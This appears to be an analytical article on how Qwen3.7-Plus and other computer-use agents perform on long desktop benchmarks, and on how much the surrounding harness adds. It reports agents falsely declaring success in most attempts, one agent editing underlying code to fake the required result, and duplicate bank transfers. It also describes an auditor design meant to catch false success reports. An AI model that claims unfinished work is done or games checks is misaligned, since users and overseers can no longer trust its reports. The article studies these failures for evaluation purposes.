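XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, built *OSWorld 2.0* with outside collaborators. The median of its 108 tasks takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld, whose "Verified" version Alibaba used at the launch. The 1.6-hour figure is rough, because two annotators gave each task a range, such as two to five hours, and the lab combined the midpoints.

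A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90 percent of the tasks. They learned each program from tutorials and documentation, drew ideas from online discussions and their own work, and prepared the files, the starting state and the scoring code. The lab runs its own imitations of 31 websites, including Gmail, Slack and an online bank, so every agent starts with the same inbox and account balance. In some tasks, a message arrives halfway through and changes the requirements. In others, the agent has to ask a simulated user for information that only the user can give.

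Two people then completed each task to check the instructions and the scoring, and several AI agents attempted it. These trials exposed loopholes, such as a request for the shortest walking route that an agent could satisfy with a driving route.

The scoring code checks only the final state, so an agent can complete the steps in any order. An average task has about 27 checkpoints, such as the right amount in one field of a form. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent meets, while the binary score counts only tasks where it meets them all. Ordinary code awards most of the credit, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 decides the remaining 11.5 percent by answering yes-or-no questions, for example about an edited image.

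The binary score is strict. An agent that had a 95 percent chance of meeting each of 27 checkpoints, independently of the others, would fully complete only a quarter of the tasks.

### Three tasks out of 108

| Model | Fully completed | Partial score | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | $33.60 |
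| Qwen-UI-Agent | 13.9% | 40.0% | 136 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95 | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 327 | $2.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | 179 | $6.60 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | 173.5 | $3.80 |

XLANG Lab ran every model in this table except Qwen-UI-Agent, whose results come from the MAI-UI Team. The MAI-UI Team's report repeats the lab's figures for Plus exactly, so the two publications contain only one measurement of Plus. A researcher from Alibaba's Qwen team was among the lab's advisers, so there is little reason to suspect the lab treated Plus unfairly.

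The MAI-UI Team ranks its own agent, Qwen-UI-Agent, second for completed tasks and third for the partial score. Its table leaves out Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. When they are included, Qwen-UI-Agent ranks third for completed tasks and fifth for the partial score. It completed five times as many tasks as Plus, though it could also batch its actions and use commands.

Plus's 2.8 percent represents three completed tasks. With so few successes, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 8 percent. The upper end is the true success rate $p$ at which an agent would have only a 2.5 percent chance of completing three tasks or fewer:

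$$\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{108}{k}p^k(1-p)^{108-k}=0.025$$

The solution is $p \approx 0.079$. Plus may be as good as Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M3, which completed five tasks each. Opus 4.8 completed roughly 22, which gives an interval of about 13 to 29 percent, so the gap between it and Plus is much too large to be luck.

The settings favoured Opus, which ran at its highest reasoning level and could take several actions per step, while Plus ran with thinking mode off and took one action at a time. But Opus still completed 18.5 percent of the tasks when limited to single actions, and even with thinking mode on, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M3 did little better than Plus. The step limit can't explain most of Plus's failures either. Each agent had up to 500 steps, and Plus averaged 173.5, so it could have reached the limit in at most about a third of its attempts.

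Few of Plus's failures were near misses. Excluding the three tasks it completed, its average partial score was 19 percent, compared with about 43 percent for Opus 4.8. The lab's breakdown by type of difficulty implies that all three completed tasks required the agent to combine facts from several sources and resolve conflicting information.

Plus cost $3.80 per attempt, but only three of its 108 attempts succeeded, so each completed task cost about $137. That is still cheaper than Opus 4.8, at around $350 per completed task. A customer would also have to pay someone to find the three good results.

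### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one task, a user who attended the NeurIPS conference and gave a talk at Stanford wants the travel costs reimbursed. XLANG Lab published a 493-step trajectory, probably by Claude Opus 4.7, judging from the lab's discussion of that model's mistakes.

1. By step 9, the agent has read the guidelines, which give a separate account code for each type of expense.
2. By step 102, it has gone through the receipts in the inbox. One lists $1,846.00 for four nights, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38. The agent needs the total, $2,353.99.
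3. At step 139, it opens an old expense report to find the user's employee number and cost centre, which no email contains.
4. At step 249, it checks the flights and accommodation against the bank account.
5. At step 274, it runs a Python script that assembles the evidence into three documents.
6. From step 290, it fills in the form. It enters five expenses, attaches the documents, chooses an approver and submits the claim at step 492.

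The agent earned a partial score of 0.76 because it made a mistake with the location for the daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. Under binary scoring, the attempt fails, and an accounts department might well send the claim back.

### How the agents failed

XLANG Lab examined trajectories from all the models it tested and concluded that the agents could usually click and write code well enough, but that their main weakness was keeping track of information. In a purchase-order task, the manager posts new messages that raise the hardware budget and change the approved vendor, and agents kept following the old rules. In a visa task, the financial certificate shows $12,000 although the programme costs $18,000. Weaker agents submitted the application anyway instead of asking the user for a new certificate. Agents also forgot details they had read hundreds of steps earlier.

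Other failures came from the agent loop itself. In one task, a pop-up on a hotel-booking site keeps moving, so the close button is somewhere else by the time the agent clicks. Plus scored zero on all six tasks of this type. GPT-5.5 averaged 57.8 percent. In at least one of the tasks, it scored by writing a script that played a browser game.

Agents had a third problem with specialised work. One spent 202 steps modelling a metal bracket from an engineering drawing. The result looked right but had the wrong geometry, and the attempt scored 0.35.

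Agents rarely caught such errors. The lab labelled the behaviour of four other models in detail and found that they stopped too early, or wrongly declared success, in 75 to 83 percent of their attempts. Recovering from and fixing mistakes made up less than 7 percent of their activity. The lab classed 18 percent of Plus's work as churn, meaning it searched, retried and changed its approach without settling on one. Only MiniMax M3 had a higher share.

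### From 73 percent to 3 percent

Plus's 73.3 percent on OSWorld-Verified and 2.8 percent on the longer tasks are compatible. Suppose a long task is a chain of $m$ short ones, all of which must succeed. If $s$ is the success rate on short tasks, the success rate on long ones is

$$P = s^m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \frac{\ln P}{\ln s}$$

For Plus, $m = \ln 0.028 / \ln 0.733 \approx 11.5$. The two scores are consistent if completing a long task is about as hard as completing eleven or twelve short ones in a row. The same calculation gives values between 8 and 11 for Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M3.

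This rule of thumb explains why models that look similar on short tasks differ so much on long ones. If a long task is like a chain of ten short ones, a model that completes 73 percent of short tasks completes about 4 percent of long ones, and a model that completes 83 percent completes about 16 percent. The long tasks take people 48 times as long as the short ones, so a chain of about ten, rather than 48, suggests that agents recover from many of their mistakes. But the rule doesn't account for difficulties that are rare in short tasks, such as requirements that change halfway through.

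Within the benchmark, success also falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 completed 24 percent of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes and 5 percent of those that take between 137 and 163 minutes. XLANG Lab analysed four models by task length, and none completed any of the 17 longest tasks. The lab did not publish this breakdown for Plus.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Benchmarks usually give an agent one attempt per task, which doesn't show whether it would succeed again. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently Kimi K2.6 succeeds in *DeskCraft*, a benchmark of 538 tasks in desktop programs such as the 3D tool Blender. They did not test Plus, but Kimi K2.6 is a close stand-in because it has almost the same score on OSWorld-Verified.

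On a subset of the standard tasks, Kimi K2.6 succeeded 28.7 percent of the time with one attempt. With six attempts, it completed 45.6 percent of the tasks at least once. The share it completed in every attempt fell as the number of attempts grew. For a task with success probability $p$, the chances over $k$ independent attempts are

$$P(\text{at least once}) = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{every time}) = p^k$$

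If every task had the same chance of success, $p$ = 28.7 percent, the agent would succeed at least once in six attempts on 87 percent of the tasks. It actually did so on only 45.6 percent. Its average success rate on those tasks was therefore about 63 percent (28.7 divided by 45.6). At that rate, an agent is almost certain to succeed at least once in six attempts and has a 6 percent chance of succeeding in all six.

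A single success, such as the vocabulary app, could therefore come from an agent that fails the same task more than a third of the time.

More steps might not have helped the weaker runs. When Wang and colleagues raised Kimi K2.6's limit from 100 steps to 300, it completed only 13 more tasks, none after step 200.

The eleven-hour run took more than 1,000 model calls, about six times as many as Plus averaged per attempt at XLANG Lab's tasks. That difference doesn't make Alibaba's account implausible, because the agent could use commands, wrote the requirements itself, and didn't have to find a necessary fact in an old email or adjust to a budget that changed halfway through. A mistake in one screen of a vocabulary app also leaves the rest usable, while one wrong field in an expense claim fails the whole task under binary scoring.

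But those same conditions limit what a customer can infer from the run. Customers can expect Plus to fail most long on-screen tasks with exact requirements, and some of those failures to look like finished work.

### The best agents in late 2026

*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 300 tasks in November. There were 48 tasks on each of six platforms, and the other 12 involved both a computer and a phone. People completed 77.3 percent of the tasks on average, and the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 68.5 percent.

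| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6-Astra | Gemini 4 Argon | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6 | 85.4 | 89.6 | 95.8 | 6.3 |
| Web | 76.9 | 70.8 | 87.5 | 81.3 | 6.3 |
| Android | 72.6 | 81.3 | 77.1 | 66.7 | 31.3 |
| Windows | 78.4 | 62.5 | 66.7 | 58.3 | 6.3 |
| macOS | 79.8 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 39.6 | 4.2 |
| iOS | 75.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| Computer and phone | 83.3 | 83.3 | 58.3 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
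| Average | 77.3 | 68.5 | 66.1 | 58.6 | 13.1 |

Opus 5.5's lead depends on an average that gives the 12 two-device tasks as much weight as the 48 on each platform. GPT-6-Astra completed 201 tasks and Opus 5.5 completed 200.

People did about equally well on every platform, but the agents' results varied widely. All three leading models beat people on Linux, which OSWorld and many other test environments run on. The best agent trailed people by 26 points on macOS, where Plus copied the Stocks app, and by 34 points on iOS. A high score on a Linux benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will perform on a Mac or an iPhone.

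An average *OS-Omni* task took people about 68 steps but only 3 minutes and 21 seconds, far less time than the workflows that XLANG Lab tested. The 68.5 percent result therefore does not mean that agents have mastered long tasks.

Shen and colleagues did not test Plus. The newer Qwen3.8-Max completed 13.1 percent of their tasks, including three of the 48 Linux tasks. This is surprisingly low, since the older Plus completed 73 percent of the Ubuntu tasks in OSWorld-Verified. *OS-Omni* is harder, but a poor match between the model and the researchers' harness may also have contributed.

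Some attempts that seemed to be going well ended badly. In a simulated bank, one agent submitted the same transfer twice. In a travel app, another made five confirmed bookings, but one was a duplicate and a booking the user needed was missing.

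## Experiments that separate the model from the software around it

The success rates and June demonstrations of Qwen3.7-Plus all result from the model and a harness working together. The Decoder reports that a "hybrid agent system" built the vocabulary app, but neither the publication nor Alibaba Cloud names the harness or says whether one copy of the model did everything or several copies planned, built and checked. To find out how much the model contributes, researchers have to change either the model or the harness while keeping the other the same.

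In *LongHorizon-Harness*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba's DreamX Team kept Qwen3.7-Plus and changed the harness. They built a layer of software that runs on top of an existing harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and measured how much it helped.

### One model in three roles

An ordinary agent loop keeps old screenshots, failed clicks and the agent's notes about what it has finished in one growing history. The longer this history gets, the harder it is for the agent to determine the current state of the task. If the agent wrongly treats a step as complete, later steps build on the mistake.

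LongHorizon-Harness keeps the task state in a separate record. The record lists the requirements, the files the agent has produced and the facts it has discovered, and it marks each entry as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. Three copies of the model share the work:

1. The manager reads the record and writes a contract for one subtask, with a goal, criteria for accepting the result and limits on what may change. It cannot see the screen or open a file.
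2. The executor starts with an empty history and has up to 30 minutes to fulfil the contract, using either the GUI or commands. Afterwards the harness keeps only its short report.
3. The auditor also starts afresh. It has five minutes to compare the screen and files with the contract, and it may not change anything that matters to the task.
4. The manager updates the record from the audit. It then writes another contract, ends the task, declares it blocked or asks the user for help. A task can go through 25 rounds.

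In Ma and colleagues' design, the manager bases its decisions only on the user's original task, the current record and all the audit reports so far. It does not receive the executor's report, so a false claim of success in that report cannot change the record directly. The executor's report goes to the auditor, which uses it to find the relevant files and windows.

In one task, the agent had to use LibreOffice to correct the heading styles in a document. With plain Claude Code, Plus edited the document's underlying code instead. The headings looked right, but the agent scored 0 because it had skipped the required program. With LongHorizon-Harness, the executor used LibreOffice, the auditor confirmed the style of all 15 headings in the file, and the agent scored 0.89. In another task, the agent in plain Claude Code noticed that a dialog in the network tool Wireshark was not responding, but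 kept returning to it for more than 400 steps.

The auditor is less independent than a human inspector because it is the same model as the executor and may misread the task in the same way. Ma and colleagues found that a misunderstood contract could lead to a wrong answer that the auditor confidently approved.

### Scores with and without the harness

| Test of Qwen3.7-Plus | Without LongHorizon-Harness | With it | Other differences |
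|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, tasks passed | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many tokens |
| WeaveBench, average score | 0.702 | 0.835 | as above |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer tokens |
| OSWorld 2.0, fully completed | 2.8% | 8.3% | commands, thinking mode, evaluator, 3.6 times as many output tokens |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial score | 21.5% | 35.2% | as above |

On WeaveBench and Terminal-Bench, Ma and colleagues ran Plus in Claude Code, first without and then with their own layer, so these comparisons best isolate the layer's effect. For OSWorld 2.0, they took the lower scores from the benchmark's official results.

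WeaveBench has 114 tasks in eight areas, including documents, games and design. Every task requires both clicks and commands, so WeaveBench is the most similar of the three benchmarks to the vocabulary project. Claude Opus 4.7 reads and scores each trajectory, and a score of 0.8 or more counts as a pass. Plus passed 59 tasks in plain Claude Code and 92 with the extra layer, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

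Counting passes exaggerates the improvement. In the games category, Plus passed five more tasks with the harness, but four of them had already scored between 0.72 and 0.75 without it and gained only 0.08 to 0.14. In the desktop category, the pass rate rose by 5.6 points while the average score fell slightly.

The harness also gave the agent a tool for saving the screenshots that some tasks require as evidence. Ma and colleagues do not say whether the plain agent had this tool. If it did not, part of the improvement comes from the tool.

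The reported score of 80.7 percent for Plus is nearly double the best official WeaveBench result, 41.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. But Plus had administrator rights on the test machine, whereas the official runs used an ordinary account. The extra rights may have helped considerably, since Plus scored ten points more than Opus even in plain Claude Code.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, all of which involve only commands. Ma and colleagues ran each task three times, and the harness raised successes from 186 to 206 out of 267. If all attempts were independent, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in twenty. System administration improved most, from 16 to 24 successes out of 27, probably because an auditor can check whether a program is installed or a service is running. Mathematics fell from 11 to 9 out of 12, and although an auditor can reject a wrong proof, it can't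 make the model better at mathematics.

A harness that uses more tokens might do better because the model works longer. Ma and colleagues did not give plain Claude Code a matching token budget on WeaveBench, for example by allowing it a second attempt. On Terminal-Bench, the harness did better with fewer tokens, which suggests that longer work is only part of the explanation.

### Four changes at once on OSWorld 2.0

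Plus completed three of the 108 long desktop tasks in the official run and nine with LongHorizon-Harness. The official agent could only click and type, one action at a time, with thinking mode off. In the LongHorizon-Harness run, the agent also had a command line and thinking mode at its highest setting. The improvement therefore reflects all of these changes combined, and the two runs don't show how much of it came from the manager and auditor.

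Qwen3.7-Plus also served as the evaluator and the simulated user in the new run. In the official setup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 decides about 11.5 percent of the credit. If Plus had granted all of that credit and Sonnet none, the partial score would have risen by about 11.5 points. It rose by 13.7, so a generous evaluator cannot account for all of the improvement. A helpful simulated user could also have contributed a little, but only six tasks are classed as needing the user's help.

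Some of the new completions probably depended on the command line. Plus had scored zero every time on the six tasks where the screen keeps changing, such as the one with the moving pop-up. With the new harness it completed three of them, which accounted for half of the net increase in completed tasks. A script can react to a moving target much faster than a model that must process a new screenshot before each click.

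Ma and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Claude Opus 4.7 on 34 of the tasks, and the number completed rose from 7 to 12. (Their abstract gives 20.0 and 34.3 percent, which fits the same counts out of 35.) The agent completed eight new tasks but failed three it had completed before, and its score on two of those fell from 1 to 0, so a second layer of planning and checking can make an agent fail tasks that a simpler one completes.

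The experiments did not include an ablation, a test that removes the parts of the harness one at a time, so it is unclear whether the auditor, the separate record or the fresh start for each subtask matters most.

### Seventeen games, two models and two harnesses

On WeaveBench's 17 games tasks, Ma and colleagues tested every combination of two models and two harnesses. The average scores were:

| Model | Claude Code | LongHorizon-Harness |
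|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.524 | 0.733 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.680 | 0.809 |

In plain Claude Code, replacing Plus with Opus raised the score by 0.156. Keeping Plus and adding the harness raised it by 0.209, which put Plus ahead of Opus in plain Claude Code. When both models had the harness, Opus led by 0.076. Changing the model made about twice as much difference in plain Claude Code as it did with the harness, so the model doesn't account for a fixed share of the result.

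Nearly all of Plus's gain in average score with the harness came from six games where the plain agent had scored 0.04 or less. One of them, a poker task, went from 0 to 0.92. The average across the other eleven games hardly changed, so the harness did little for games that Plus could already handle.

Plus improved with the harness but used more than three times as many tokens, 34.3 million per game instead of 10.7 million. Opus used a third fewer with the harness, 11.1 million instead of 16.5 million. Ma and colleagues' explanation is that a stronger model fulfils its contracts in fewer rounds, while a weaker one has to repeat and repair its work.

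### A second harness with other models

Wu and colleagues tested a similar idea with StructAgent, their harness for desktop tasks. It has a planner, a verifier and an actor that operates the computer, and only the verifier can mark a requirement as met. They also ran the two smaller Qwen models in rival harnesses, with the same 100-step limit and scoring. The table gives success rates on OSWorld-Verified in percent.

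| Harness | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone in a basic loop | 27.0 | 31.6 | 75.2 |
| VLAA-GUI | 40.2 | 48.2 | not tested |
| Agent S3 | 40.8 | 60.2 | not tested |
| OS-Symphony | 43.3 | 52.8 | not tested |
| StructAgent | 46.9 | 62.2 | 78.9 |

Here too, the value of a better model depended on the harness. Moving from the 9-billion-parameter model to the 27-billion one added 4.6 points in the basic loop and 19.4 in Agent S3. The better harness therefore widened the gap between the models, whereas in the games tasks it narrowed the gap. The smaller model may have been too weak to make good use of Agent S3's planning.

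Wu and colleagues did not run Qwen3.7-Plus in StructAgent. MiniMax M3 is the closest substitute because the two models score about the same without StructAgent, which raised M3's score by 3.7 points. Plus might gain a similarly small amount on short tasks, where an agent has less progress to keep track of.

Another experiment examined one part of the harness, the verifier, on its own. Using 354 finished attempts by Qwen3.5-27B, it compared a verifier that can read files, web addresses and command output with one that sees only screenshots. The first recognised 81 percent of the successful attempts, and the screenshot-only verifier recognised 67 percent. The two were about equally reliable when they reported a success. For example, an exported image may not appear on the screen, but a verifier with file access can check the disk for it.

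### Why commands and clicks work well together

The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* includes a task in which the agent has to find a particular city photo and some usable weather filters among many image files. An agent restricted to the GUI would have to open the images one by one. Qwen-UI-Agent wrote a short script that pasted them all into a single montage, so the model still chose by sight but had to look only once. If there were 30 images, opening each would take at least 30 calls to the model, while the montage would take about two. The agent then went back to clicking to combine the images and edit a presentation.

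The GUI can also reveal mistakes that a command misses. In a bookkeeping task, an earlier version of the agent extracted the text of a receipt with a command and recorded a withdrawal as income. After further training, the agent opened the image of the receipt, entered the amount as an expense and read the spreadsheet back to check the entry. The MAI-UI Team reports that this training increased how often the agent changed something with a command and then inspected the result on screen, from 40.2 to 52.4 percent of attempts.

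Batching actions also saves time, because the harness executes them one after another without calling the model in between. Qwen-UI-Agent once filled in an email with a batch of 21 actions and stopped when the attachment window opened, because it needed a new screenshot.

| Qwen-UI-Agent's behaviour | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Commands, share of all actions | 40.7% | 55.1% |
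| Tasks with at least one command | 92.0% | 98.2% |
| Batched actions, share of all actions | 39.6% | 41.6% |
| Tasks with at least one batch | 62.1% | 88.9% |
| Batches that mix clicks and commands | 11.0% | 20.3% |

The average batch contains 3.1 actions. The MAI-UI Team describes the 40 percent both as a share of actions and as a share of the model's outputs, and the number of calls saved depends on which is meant. If 40 of every 100 actions are in batches, the agent needs 60 calls for the single actions and about 13 for the batches, which is 27 percent fewer calls than without batching. If 40 percent of the outputs are batches, the average call contains 0.6 + 0.4 × 3.1 = 1.84 actions, and the agent needs 46 percent fewer calls.

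These figures show how often the agent used commands and batches, but not how much they raised its success rate. Both of its OSWorld scores are for the full system, with commands and batches available. The official OSWorld 2.0 results, which Ma and colleagues reprint, come closest to isolating the effect of batching. Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 18.2 percent of the tasks with batches and 13.9 percent with single actions, but its partial score was almost the same, at 48.9 and 49.1 percent. For Opus 4.8, batching added 2.1 points to full completion and 5.5 to the partial score. With only 108 tasks, these differences are too small to prove much.

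There is no comparable result for commands with Plus. A clean test would run Plus on OSWorld 2.0 in LongHorizon-Harness with the command line switched off and every other setting unchanged.

### Better pointing through training or zooming

In *DeskForge*, Gurbuz, Nassar and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich, IBM and Microsoft kept the software fixed and changed one of the agent's two models. The planner, Qwen3.6-27B, stayed the same, while the researchers trained a smaller action model to carry out its instructions on the screen. The training taught the action model to find elements in crowded desktop scenes, where real programs overlap and buttons look similar. It used 200,000 examples, each with a screenshot, an instruction and the correct target.

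With Qwen3.5-4B as the action model, the agent completed 31 of 119 website tasks before the training and 50 after it. On 100 longer tasks in the OpenApps test environment, it completed 3 before and 15 after. Three other action models also improved on both sets. Only the action model's weights changed, so the software around it did not cause the gains. Accurate pointing evidently matters a lot when the action model is small, even though the planner makes the larger decisions.

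The training may have taught some models the expected answer format as well as pointing. On new desktop scenes, Gemma4-E4B's average accuracy rose from 12 to 85 percent, which suggests that it had struggled with the format at first. Qwen3.5-4B's rose from 76 to 88 percent, so its improvement more likely came from better pointing.

Software also improved Qwen3.7-Plus's pointing. The MAI-UI Team measured 68.9 percent for Plus on ScreenSpot-Pro when it saw the screenshot once, and 79.0 percent when it could zoom in. Alibaba published the higher figure at launch. Zooming added 10.1 points without any change to the model, nearly as much as the 11.5 points that DeskForge training added for Qwen3.5-4B on the same benchmark.

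This makes Alibaba's launch comparison less convincing. The comparison lists Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 68 percent each, almost the same as Plus's score without zooming. Nearly all of Plus's lead came from the software if those two models couldn't zoom in on the screenshot, but it came from the model if they could.

### The claim of stable performance

Alibaba claims that Plus performs stably in Claude Code, OpenClaw, Qwen Code and other harnesses, The Standard reported. Testing this would require running the same tasks in each harness with the same permissions and time limits. No results from such a test of Plus have appeared.

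Alibaba Cloud makes the same claim for Qwen3.7-Max, partly on the grounds that the model's benchmark scores come from many harnesses. According to its notes, the SkillsBench score comes from OpenCode, the NL2Repo score from Claude Code and the SWE-bench scores from an internal tool. But good scores on different tests in different harnesses do not show that the model would do as well on the same test in another harness. Alibaba Cloud's comparison across harnesses on two other benchmarks is more relevant, but it also covers only Max.

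Other models are far from stable. The official WeaveBench results, as reprinted by Ma and colleagues, give these pass rates in percent:

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 41.2 | 14.9 |
| OpenClaw | 35.1 | 33.3 |
| Hermes Agent | 28.1 | 31.6 |
| Codex CLI | 13.2 | 35.1 |

Each model did best in its own maker's harness and worst in the rival's. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three times as many tasks in Claude Code as in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Training on the same task in different harnesses, as Alibaba does, is a sensible way to reduce such differences, and Plus may well vary less across harnesses than these two models.

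Two scores give weak evidence that Plus performs consistently in different software. It scored 70.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at launch, in the benchmark's own Terminus harness, and 69.7 percent on version 2.1 in Claude Code. However, the test versions differ, and neither score comes from OpenClaw or Qwen Code. LongHorizon-Harness shows that Plus can gain 29 points on WeaveBench from a change in the surrounding software. This does not contradict Alibaba's claim, because LongHorizon-Harness adds a layer to Claude Code instead of comparing the three products Alibaba named.

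### What carries over to the June demonstrations

Nothing connects LongHorizon-Harness to the system Alibaba used in June, and Ma and colleagues published their work two months later. Their results make it plausible that a good harness contributed a lot to the eleven-hour vocabulary run, but they can't show that it did. Plus might have finished the app in a basic loop, perhaps after several failed attempts. Or the June system might have had its own manager and auditor, and the project would have failed after an hour without them.

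The benchmarks also differ from the demonstrations, which limits any estimate. WeaveBench tasks have fixed requirements and an outside judge, while the vocabulary agent wrote its own requirements and tests. For the server purchase, an auditor could have confirmed that the new machine was running, but it would have inspected the order only after the executor placed it. A check before payment would have to be part of the contract or the harness's permissions.

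Alibaba could run a small experiment to determine how much of the result came from Plus and how much from the software around it. It would give the vocabulary prompt to Plus in the June system, to Plus in plain Claude Code, and to another model in both. Each combination would get perhaps ten attempts, and outside testers would try the finished apps. Until then, a customer who connects Plus to plain Claude Code should not assume that it will work as well as it did in Alibaba's system. Ma and colleagues have released the code for LongHorizon-Harness, so that customer can at least add a manager and an auditor and see whether the extra tokens improve the results enough to justify using them.
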